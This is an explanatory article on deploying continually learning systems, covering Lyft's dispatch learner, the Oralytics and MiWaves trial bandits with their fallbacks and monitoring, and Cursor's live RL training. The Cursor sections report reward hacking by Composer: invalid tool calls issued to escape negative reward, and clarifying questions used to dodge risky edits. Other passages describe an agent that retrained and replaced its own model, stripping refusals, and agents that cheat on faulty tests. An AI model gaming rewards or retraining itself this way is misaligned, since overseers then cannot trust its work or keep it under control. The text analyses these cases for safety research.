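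Such overlaps are probably common. *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs for Designing Simultaneous Temporal Experiments*, by Xiong, Chin and Taylor, starts from a ride-hailing platform where several teams independently test pricing and matching changes at the same time. Launching Lyft's learner required many teams to agree, which Azagirre and colleagues describe as a challenge in itself. Martin also worried that if people lose track of what the algorithm is doing, they won't know how to improve it.

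### Lyft's later practice

Lyft was still using its learner in early 2023, according to Kellogg Insight, but it is unclear whether it still does. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lyft still matches in cycles of a few seconds and scores each possible match on factors such as predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and driver utilisation. The paper's description doesn't mention learned driver values, though they could be part of the scoring.

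The study is about a different change, offering a ride to several drivers at once because drivers often decline or ignore Lyft's offers. Contacting more drivers now leaves fewer for the next request, so the researchers set a threshold for how much each extra driver must add. The threshold serves roughly the same purpose as V(s) in the 2021 learner, but engineers choose it by hand and use the same value everywhere.

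The idea was tested in a simulator built from 25 minutes of Lyft data, partly because live experiments are expensive and risky. Offering each ride to up to three drivers and giving it to the first who accepted reduced the average time to find a driver from about 43 seconds to 39. The simulated drivers didn't change how often they accepted rides, and only a live test could check whether real drivers would behave the same way.

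Lyft has also looked for ways to measure effects that appear too slowly to show up in a switchback's blocks of a few hours, such as longer waits gradually driving riders away. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Lyft — Beyond A/B Testing* (2026), a third-party summary of a post by Lyft, the company first estimates how a policy changes experiences such as waits and cancellations, then how those experiences affect people's later use of the service. It checks the combined forecast by running different policies in different regions for longer periods.

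## Oralytics: an online learner in a registered clinical trial

Lyft's engineers could revise their learner for more than a year until every metric looked good. Researchers running a clinical trial have much less freedom because they must register their plan in advance and follow it. Oralytics, a phone app paired with an electric toothbrush, ran a live learner under those rules. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm and what happened when the researchers deployed it.

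The app encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush twice a day for two minutes. From September 2023 to July 2024, the researchers ran a trial with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each took part for 70 days, and about five people joined every two weeks. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt shortly before their usual brushing time, for a total of about 11,000 decisions. Some prompts offered a gift or a donation to the participant's chosen charity, and others gave feedback or information about brushing.

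### How the learner decided

The reward was the quality of the participant's brushing, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for sending a prompt. The penalty applied only to people who had recently received many prompts, and part of it applied only if they were also brushing well. People may start to ignore prompts if they get too many, so today's prompt can make next week's less useful. This breaks the contextual-bandit assumption that an action affects only the immediate reward. The penalty roughly corrects for this delayed effect, which allowed the trial to use a bandit.

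The learner estimated the benefit of a prompt with a weighted sum:

benefit = β₀ + β₁ × evening + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent prompts + β₄ × app use

"Evening" is 1 in the evening and 0 in the morning, and "app use" is 1 if the participant opened the app the day before. The other two variables are averages over the past week, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each β, the learner kept a range of plausible values that narrowed as data came in. Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with probability equal to the chance that its benefit is positive.

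The researchers' starting estimates were 53 seconds for β₄, with a standard deviation of 56, and zero for β₀, with a standard deviation of 17. Suppose the algorithm is making a morning decision about someone whose recent brushing and prompts are both at the middle of their scales. If she opened the app yesterday, the estimated benefit of a prompt is 53 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 59, so the chance that it helps is 82%. If she didn't, the estimated benefit is zero and the chance is 50%.

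Ordinary Thompson sampling is hard to replicate when an action has no effect, because two trials can end with very different policies by chance. Suppose prompts are useless, but the first few weeks of data happen to suggest a benefit of 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of a positive benefit is then 84%, so Thompson sampling sends a prompt 84% of the time. With a hundred times as much data, the estimate might be 0.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.2, which still gives 84%. In a second trial, the estimate might be −0.2 seconds with the same standard deviation, which gives 16%.

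Oralytics therefore used a smooth function of the benefit x, averaged over its plausible values:

ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / (1 + c × e^(−bx))^k

The constants b, c and k set the shape of the curve. Benefits of 0.2 and −0.2 seconds now give almost the same probability, so repeated trials should produce more similar policies.

L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest probabilities of sending a prompt. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations. With those limits, someone for whom prompts seemed useless would still get one about every five days. But the log would always contain both actions with known probabilities, and no record would need a weight above 10 in off-policy evaluation. The learner would also keep exploring, so it could recover from an unlucky start.

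Every Sunday, the learner updated its estimates using everyone's data so far, and the new policy took effect without a release gate. All participants shared one set of estimates, so someone who joined in spring benefited from data collected in autumn. Decisions could differ between people only through the four inputs.

### Registering a learner before it runs

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register clinical trials in advance. If they change a treatment halfway through, other scientists can't tell exactly what the participants received or repeat the study. Because the Oralytics policy changes every week, Trella and colleagues treated the learner as part of the registered treatment and let it run without ad hoc changes. In the terms used earlier, L is fixed and public, while the sequence of policies π_t depends on the data.

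The trial's registry entry was posted in November 2022, according to Syfrah (2022), a site that republishes trial records. In the entry, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, the researchers commit to making prompts less likely when the evidence suggests that prompts have no effect or a negative one.

Preregistration helps a safety case because it stops a team from quietly replacing a learner whose results are disappointing. It also means that the learner tested before launch is the one participants get. It doesn't make the learner good, and its value depends on how much detail is public before the trial starts. The journal article with the full protocol appeared in February 2024, five months after the trial began.

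### Simulators built without any prompts

The researchers compared candidate learners in simulators before the trial. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that they had data from ROBAS 2, an earlier study that recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days. ROBAS 2 used earlier versions of the toothbrush and app and sent no prompts.

The data could therefore show how often people skip brushing and how much they vary, but not how they respond to a prompt. The designers had to assume those responses, with advice from experts in oral and behavioral health. Simulating learners offline in this way can show which one performs best with sparse, noisy data if prompts work roughly as assumed, but it can't show that prompts work. The team also ran a pilot with ten participants in spring 2023.

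The Oralytics team used simulators to test whether participants should share a policy. Separate policies could be tailored to each person, but each would have to learn from at most 140 decisions. Sharing did better in every version of the simulator. After the trial, Trella and colleagues repeated the comparison in a new simulator fitted to the trial data. The shared policy averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing per decision, and the separate policies averaged 69.4. The two approaches did not clearly differ among the quarter of participants who brushed least. The researchers concluded that pooling had been worthwhile, but a gain of 0.3 seconds hardly matters for dental health.

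### Three fallbacks

Every morning, the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each participant's 70 days and sent it to her phone when she opened the app. It chose the first day's prompts using her latest data. For the next two weeks, it used the learner's policy with her last known brushing average and assumed she wouldn't open the app. After that, it decided the prompts by coin flips. A phone that lost contact with the server could keep following its last schedule.

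| Problem | Fallback | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The phone doesn't get a new schedule | Follow the last one saved on the phone | Four days, 23 or 24 people each day |
| The system can't build a schedule | Send each prompt with probability 0.5 | Three days, affecting 1, 1 and 5 people |
| Data are missing or malformed | Store them, but leave them out of the update | Eight days, one person each day |

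The first row covers two outages of the learner's server, in November and January. Altogether, the fallbacks affected about 2% of participant-days. Without them, engineers would have had to improvise changes to a registered treatment.

These fallbacks respond only to technical faults. Mao's load balancer took control away from its learner when queues grew, but nothing in Oralytics would have done so if the learner's choices had made people brush less. A coin flip was an acceptable fallback in this trial, even though it isn't a proven policy, because an unnecessary prompt does little harm and random choices produce useful data.

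### The monitoring plan

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, sort problems into three grades:

- **Red:** The problem harms participants' experience or makes the data less useful to science. An example is a learner that sends far too many prompts. Engineers have to act immediately.
- **Yellow:** The learner can't update or choose actions properly, but a fallback protects participants. Engineers have more time to fix it.
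- **Green:** Someone has to document the problem so that later analyses can allow for it.

The system emailed engineers when it detected a fault, and staff checked a dashboard every day. One yellow fault appeared as the trial grew, when the learner's server exceeded another component's limit on requests per minute. The server then received empty replies, so it couldn't determine a participant's current situation.

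Staff caught another fault by eye when they saw that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The learner was working, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones hadn't waited long enough and had sent some people blank schedules. Engineers fixed it the next business day. The researchers graded the fault green, apparently because it lay outside the learner, although participants were missing part of their treatment.

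An engineering error incorrectly saved the records of seven participants, 9% of the people in the trial, and made them unusable. This is the worst known loss of data, but it doesn't appear in the published list of faults. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's checks never found an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside its limits. This is good evidence that the learner stayed within its bounds, but weaker evidence about the whole system. A safety case should grade faults by their effect on people and data, whichever component causes them.

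The definition of a yellow fault also leaves out bad starting estimates and changes in participants' behavior, so a learner could learn the wrong policy without triggering any alerts.

### Did the learner learn anything real?

By the end of the trial, the learner's estimates suggested that prompts helped in some situations. Random noise can produce the same impression, because an estimate that changes every week will sometimes drift in one direction by luck. To tell the difference, Trella and colleagues used a resampling method from Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?* It compares the real trial with many simulated trials in which there is nothing to learn about the situation in question:

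1. Choose a situation, such as a morning after a week of poor brushing. For each weekly update, divide the estimated benefit of a prompt by its standard deviation.
2. Fit a simulator to each of the 72 participants with usable data.
3. Change the simulators so that prompts have no average effect in that situation, while keeping their effects elsewhere as close as possible to the originals.
4. Rerun the trial 500 times with the same learner, joining dates and update dates.
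5. Check whether the real estimates moved further than the simulated ones.

The researchers tested 16 situations and highlighted three:

| Situation | What the learner's estimates suggested | Could it be luck? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened | A prompt helps | Probably not |
| Morning, good brushing, more recent prompts, app opened | A prompt doesn't help | Probably not |
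| Morning, poor brushing, more recent prompts, app not opened | A prompt helps | Yes |

In the third situation, the estimated benefit of prompting rose over the trial, which looked like learning. Simulated trials in which prompts had no real benefit produced much the same rise, so the learner's estimates alone would have misled a reader. The second result is also encouraging, because the learner's initial estimate was that prompts would help people who had opened the app. The reward also subtracts a penalty for prompting, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that prompts made those people brush less.

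This is moderately good evidence that the learner found some real patterns. The comparison relies on judging whether curves separate, and testing 16 situations makes it more likely that some will separate by chance. The simulators reproduced overall patterns well, with no brushing credited at 47.3% of decision times, compared with 47.7% in the trial. They predicted individual sessions poorly, with a typical error of 79 seconds.

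The method also can't show whether learning improved anyone's brushing, because every participant had the learner and there was no group with a frozen policy for comparison. Trella and colleagues left the effect of prompts on brushing to a separate, preregistered analysis. Still, a company could run the same test on its own learner if it kept the full history of policies and action probabilities.

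### Prompts that arrived too late

The learner could decide whether to send a prompt but not when. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the system used those times throughout. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session. In 47.6% of them, the participant had already brushed when the prompt was due.

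That figure may be too high. Gullapalli and colleagues assume that prompts went out at the stated brushing time, but according to the trial's other accounts, they went out up to an hour earlier. *SigmaScheduling* (Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder problem, in which a decision about a prompt preceded 70% or fewer of the sessions for nearly a quarter of participants. Either way, many prompts came too late to help. The learner would have recorded them as prompts that didn't work, and further learning would not have let it send them earlier.

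### The second trial

The researchers planned a second trial for spring 2025, but registry data on Syfrah list a start date of January 2026 and an expected end of data collection for the main outcomes in May 2027, so the main results aren't available yet. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the trial aims to enrol 230 adults from community dental clinics for 19 weeks. Half will get the app's coaching and half only ordinary instructions, so the trial can show whether the whole package improves brushing.

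The system no longer learns whether to send a prompt. It sends one with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns only the timing:

prompt time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

If someone's routine is irregular, the uncertainty is larger and the prompt goes out earlier. The timing model updates on new data about when people brush but doesn't explore, so it is closer to a continuously trained click model than to the first trial's online-learning agent.

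Gullapalli and colleagues have preliminary results for the 20 participants who had finished by 20 April 2026. They measured how often the scheduled time fell within a set period before brushing:

| Period before brushing | Participant's stated time | Learned time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 26.0% | 19.1% |
| 2 hours | 39.2% | 43.7% |
| 3 hours | 48.8% | 58.8% |
| 5 hours | 60.8% | 75.0% |

The gains at three and five hours were statistically significant. The learned times did worse at one hour, but not significantly. Prompts scheduled earlier are less likely to be late but often arrive long before brushing. These results don't show whether better timing makes people brush more.

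### MiWaves: the same approach with daily updates

MiWaves, an app meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, had a similar learner. Its trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants, each for 30 days. The learner decided twice a day whether to send a prompt and updated every day. The MiWaves monitoring team had learned from Oralytics and automated the checks for red faults that Oralytics staff had made by hand.

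On the first day, the researchers removed some fraudulent participants, but the learner's records still listed them, so the system gave one participant an action meant for another. Engineers fixed this within a day. Later, the server ran out of memory and crashed during an update. The system hadn't marked the update as complete, so after restarting it kept using the previous policy until the next day's update succeeded.

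The choice of reward is more worrying than these faults. MiWaves rewarded its learner when people engaged with the app and its prompts, not when they used less cannabis. Engagement can be measured every day and may well lead to less cannabis use. But Meta's experiment with hearts showed that a learner can raise a convenient measure without helping people more, and monitoring for crashes would not detect this.

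### What a phone prompt can prove

The worst likely result of a bad decision in Oralytics is an annoying notification or a missed reminder. Over time, too many prompts might make someone stop using the app. The registry entry on mayo.trials.co lists no regulated drug or device and no data monitoring committee, the independent group that often oversees riskier trials.

Several of the safeguards work only because the stakes are low. Nobody could use a coin flip as the fallback for an insulin dose, or require a learner to choose a probably harmful treatment 10% of the time to keep the data useful. Mixing up two participants' prompts is a minor mistake, but the same mistake with drug doses could be fatal. Trella and colleagues note in their monitoring paper that when an action can have side effects, as a drug can, researchers restrict the choices according to the participant's condition. Oralytics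 didn't need such restrictions, so it didn't test them.

The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 79 participants had been harmed, the 95% upper limit on the risk would be almost 4% per person. Newer trials are moving to more vulnerable people while keeping the action mild. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, about half of whom will get activity suggestions from a learner. Before online learning begins, each patient will go through a period in which suggestions are sent at random with probability 0.5.

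## Cursor's coding models: new weights every few hours, where larger labs keep them fixed

The Oralytics learner updated a few coefficients once a week. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, adjusted all the weights of a large language model in response to its users' reactions, and could release the result about five hours later. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so most mistakes do little harm, but the code they keep may run for years.

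### When to show a suggestion

Cursor first used live training for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays the edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. In 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025).

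Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot, a rival, used a separate filter for this in 2022. It combined 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether she had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers instead trained Tab itself to stay quiet when it would probably be wrong. They give a simplified version of the reward:

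- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if she rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If p is the chance that she accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Tab therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code and suggesting more.

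Someone also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Under that rule, a long suggestion that a programmer reads carefully and accepts after 11 seconds is recorded as rejected.

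### Why the data have to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient method. The model chooses its suggestions partly at random, and training makes the ones that earned a positive reward more likely and the ones that earned a negative reward less likely. If s is the situation, a the action and π the policy, the direction of the update is

average of [ reward × gradient of log π(a|s) ]

The gradient is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of action a. This average reliably points towards higher reward only if the recorded actions came from the policy the engineers are updating. If they came from an older version, the average can point the wrong way.

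Suppose Tab can suggest X or Y in some situation, and that X earns 0.3 on average and Y earns 0.2. The current version shows each half the time, but an older version showed X only 10% of the time. With the two options equally likely, each record pushes the model in proportion to its reward:

| Data | Push towards X | Push towards Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 suggestions by the current version | 50 × 0.3 = 15 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |
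| 100 suggestions by the older version | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 90 × 0.2 = 18 |

The worse suggestion looks better in the old data only because it has more records there. Engineers could reweight the records, as in off-policy evaluation, by counting each X record five times and each Y record 0.56 times, which restores the totals of 15 and 10. But most of the evidence would then come from ten records, so the result would be noisy. Real updates change the model far less than in this example, so slightly old data usually do less harm.

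Cursor responded by releasing new versions quickly. In 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next update. Tab handled 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in that time. Behdin and colleagues point out that this need for speed comes from the learning method. Even if programmers' habits and tools never changed, a policy gradient learner would need fresh data until it stopped improving.

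### What Tab gained

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). For example, if the old model had made 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to about 537. The benefit was mostly fewer interruptions, which was the engineers' goal.

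These figures suggest that users' reactions make good training data. Behdin and colleagues present them as evidence that deployed agents should never stop learning, but they support that claim less well. Cursor didn't report a comparison between the live-trained model and a copy frozen after a few weeks, so the benefit of continuing to update is unknown.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began counting the accepted characters that programmers kept, and its new model raised that count by 20%. Cursor's allowance for length should reduce this problem.

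GitHub also uses reinforcement learning, but with an automatic grader. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes training the next-edit model against this grader on a large collection of unlabelled code. The grader can score any number of bad suggestions without interrupting anyone's work, though its scores may not match what a programmer would want.

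### One five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's agent for whole programming tasks. To fix a bug, for example, it reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains how Cursor extended live training to it.

Composer had learned mainly in simulated coding environments. These can imitate a computer closely, but it is much harder to imitate the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. Live training avoids that problem by using real people. A cycle runs as follows:

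1. Composer works for users, and Cursor's software records their reactions. Most users respond within an hour of an edit, for example by keeping the code or by sending an annoyed follow-up message.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from these sessions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
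4. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to people using Auto, a setting that chooses a model for them. The next cycle then collects their reactions to it.

Composer is therefore an online-learning agent with a release gate, which DiDi's dispatcher lacks. But a gate that compares each version only with its predecessor can miss a slow decline. Five-hour cycles allow up to 33 releases a week, so if the tests can't detect a drop of less than 0.2 points, the undetected drops could total nearly 6.6 points in a week. Engineers can guard against this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

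The engineers also had to move large files quickly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks says a full copy of the weights takes up about a terabyte. Many weights don't change in a single update, so engineers can send only the differences, which may be 20 times smaller. The receiving computers then rebuild an exact copy of the new model and pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load it.

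### One attempt per request

Live training gets less information from each attempt than training in simulation does. In a simulation, Dzhulgakov explains, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If two of 16 attempts succeed, the training program can compare them with the 14 failures. A real user's request gets only one attempt, and if it fails, Composer may have performed badly or the task may have been too hard. Only a very large batch of requests can show which.

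Getting only one reply to each prompt may also remove a safeguard. Comparing several replies to the same prompt gave Eshuijs and colleagues' models some protection against learning to exploit users. A live loop has to compare replies to different prompts, as Williams and colleagues did.

Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, adds that a live learner can't start from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. Cursor therefore first trains the model to reason and use tools in simulation, then improves it with live data once it is already good. This also protects users from the worst early mistakes, much as Mao and colleagues' fallback protected servers from a near-random policy.

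### What the Composer test found

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training improved three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| An edit by the agent stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These appear to be relative changes. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before, for example, about 82% would stay afterwards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or confidence intervals. Cursor has so many users that the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are still hard to interpret. The first two measures are probably close to the rewards Composer was trained to increase, so they would tend to improve even if it had found a loophole. The fall in latency could mean that Composer worked more efficiently or that it did less work. The test didn't compare five-hour updates with weekly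 ones, so it doesn't show how often Cursor needed to release a new version.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking in production. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

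Suppose, for illustration, that success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1, and that Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call gets no reward because the engineers discard the record. Training keeps making honest attempts at such tasks less likely but never penalizes broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows.

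The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples with a score of −1, which makes a broken call worse than a genuine attempt. They don't say how they discovered the problem. Counting invalid calls before discarding them would have revealed it.

The second case was harder to recognise because a good agent should ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, then get on with the work. Composer learned to ask them to put off risky edits, since part of its reward came from the edits it made and it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. In the invented example, an edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average and a question earns 0. A quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

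The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. They don't give the new formula, but one possible fix is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each question. If that amount is 0.3, Composer gets the highest average reward by asking only when an edit's chance of success is below 35%.

Tab's reward has the same structure, because showing nothing also earns 0. This works as intended for Tab, since the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can carry on typing. A Composer user has asked for work, so an agent that avoids every risky edit fails at its job. An engineer who copied Tab's reward into Composer without considering this difference could easily create the second hack.

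### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit a weakness anywhere in the system that collects users' reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users want working code and will object if they don't get it, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that engineers can use to improve the training.

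Their own cases give this argument limited support. Users probably objected to broken tool calls, but the system discarded those sessions, so the objections never affected the reward. In the second case, the engineers credit monitoring with catching the problem. Users' complaints may have helped in both cases, but someone still had to look for a pattern and change the reward.

They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture this.

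Cheating is sometimes noticed in simulation too. Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and reported that this can cause unexpected reward hacking. In one kind of task, the agent has to rebuild a feature that another agent deleted, and existing tests check the result. If the agent passes the tests without rebuilding the feature, engineers can fix the task before any customer uses the model, whereas a model that cheats in live use has already given its users bad work.

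Training on real users has one clear advantage over training in a simulation. Cassano says models can sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment and try tricks they have learned there. A model gains nothing from detecting the difference if all its rewards come from real work.

The argument is weakest for harms that users don't notice. Suppose careful edits stay in the code 80% of the time, while 85% of edits that skip a security check work at first because they are simpler. If programmers notice the missing check in 2% of those and remove them, about 83% of the careless edits stay, so both the reward and an A/B test would favour them. Users who liked the flattering GPT-4o update could see the flattery, but most programmers in this example don't see the missing check. An attacker may not find the flaw for months, and the people it hurts may be customers who have never used Cursor.

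Cursor's claim is therefore reasonable for faults that annoy a programmer within about an hour. The gate needs its own tests for security flaws and code that is hard to maintain, because the reward contains almost no information about them. Longer tasks may help a little. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before anyone checks on them. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since users would judge finished work. Cassano expects the update cycle to become longer as a result.

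### Why a general assistant is harder to update

Cursor can update its models often partly because they have a narrow job. "We care about only one task," Cassano says, meaning software engineering inside Cursor. It doesn't matter to Cursor if live training makes Composer worse at explaining a poem. Each update is much riskier for a company whose assistant also gives medical information, translates letters and teaches algebra, because the update could make the assistant worse at any of these tasks.

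Such a company has to worry about catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages earlier skills. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so improving one ability can make another worse. The damage can be severe when updates arrive one after another. Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code* (2026), gave language models 10,000 factual updates in sequence. Models updated with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new facts, or LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, could recall at most 36.3% of the facts afterwards.

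These methods also pushed perplexity above 1,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a score of 50 is roughly like choosing among 50 equally likely words. Kim's own model scored 46.4 on ordinary text, so a score above 1,000 means the updates had wrecked the models' general language ability.

Kim avoided the problem by storing new facts in a separate layer and leaving the main weights alone. That version answered 99.9% of the questions about the updated facts and 97.4% of paraphrased ones. It left 98.2% of unrelated answers unchanged, and its perplexity changed by only 0.003%. The trained part of the network was small, at 103 million weights, and adding facts one at a time is harsher than Cursor's updates from billions of tokens. The experiment shows how badly naive updating can go, but a large lab's methods would probably do better.

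A network can also gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This differs from forgetting because the network can keep its old skills. One cause involves a common type of artificial neuron, which outputs zero unless its input signal exceeds a threshold. If earlier training has raised the threshold to 10 and the signal never goes above 8, the output is always zero. A small change to the neuron's weights then makes no difference, so training never changes them. As more neurons get stuck this way, the network has fewer left to learn with.

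Behdin and colleagues list both problems as difficulties of continual learning methods but don't measure either. It is unclear how much plasticity a large commercial model would lose over months of live updates. Cursor has partly avoided the question by building Composer 2 from Kimi 2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, instead of continuing from Composer 1.5. Composer 2 therefore didn't inherit any damage that live training had done to the older model's weights.

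The most serious safety concern is that later training can erase earlier safety training. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that keeps learning could become unsafe if malicious users feed it bad data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. The paper comes from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

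Ordinary user feedback could cause the accidental kind. A programmer who is refused help breaking into someone's server is likely to send a dissatisfied reply. If that reply counts as a bad outcome, training makes refusals less likely, and few users will offset this by writing to say that a refusal was right. Simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest this could happen quickly, and that mixing in safety data might not prevent it.

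An agent might start the retraining itself. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task fine-tuned and replaced the model that powered it, although nobody had told it to train anything. Irregular found that such training can remove refusals the original model had learned.

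A company can test refusals and earlier skills before releasing each version. But a general assistant has far more abilities to check than Composer, and the amount of retesting grows with every release.

### What the large labs do

Large labs still mostly keep a general assistant's weights fixed between releases. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and gave users a new model only every few months. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) described deployed language models as "largely static", with knowledge that ends at a fixed date. Goemans and colleagues give forgetting as the reason labs keep weights fixed.

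Larger labs also use their users' reactions. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings, then tested the new version and released it as a single update. At Cursor, a reaction can change the model that other people use sooner, which leaves less time for testing.

To make continual learning practical, Google's researchers propose a "sleep" phase that would let a model absorb new facts and improve its reasoning while limiting how much it forgets. A separate phase would also be a natural place where a lab could choose to add a release gate.

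Other researchers would remove the pause. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a small network that generates adjustments to a model's weights from what a user says, and keeps revising them during the session. The shared base network stays the same size, and the adjustments carry knowledge that would otherwise take up space in the prompt. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that edits its own weights. Fan's team tested this by damaging the model and having it repair the error, and larger models did better. Downes thinks the paper could eventually be seen as a major turning point.

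These are research proposals, and none of them commits a large lab to changing a public assistant's weights during use. They also make governance harder, because if each user's session produces its own weights, a lab can't test every version before someone relies on it. The lab would have to test the procedure that generates the weights.

SpaceX, a much larger company that also develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026). The two companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5, which *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes as the first model SpaceX's AI business trained with Cursor.

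At the end of November, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX kept the harness, the software through which a model reads files and uses tools. Users can still choose models from other companies. It is unclear whether SpaceX has continued the five-hour updates or plans to use them for Grok.

### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

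A model with fixed weights still behaves differently when its prompt changes. An application can save notes from one conversation and insert them into later prompts, so the change in behavior can last as long as the notes do.

Composer already does something similar within a task. It can read about 200,000 tokens at a time, so on a long job it writes a summary of its work and starts again from the summary. Cassano says this lets it work for millions of tokens. A mistake in an early summary can therefore influence everything that follows, even if no weight has changed.

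Small changes in what agents read can also make them more likely to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. They could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

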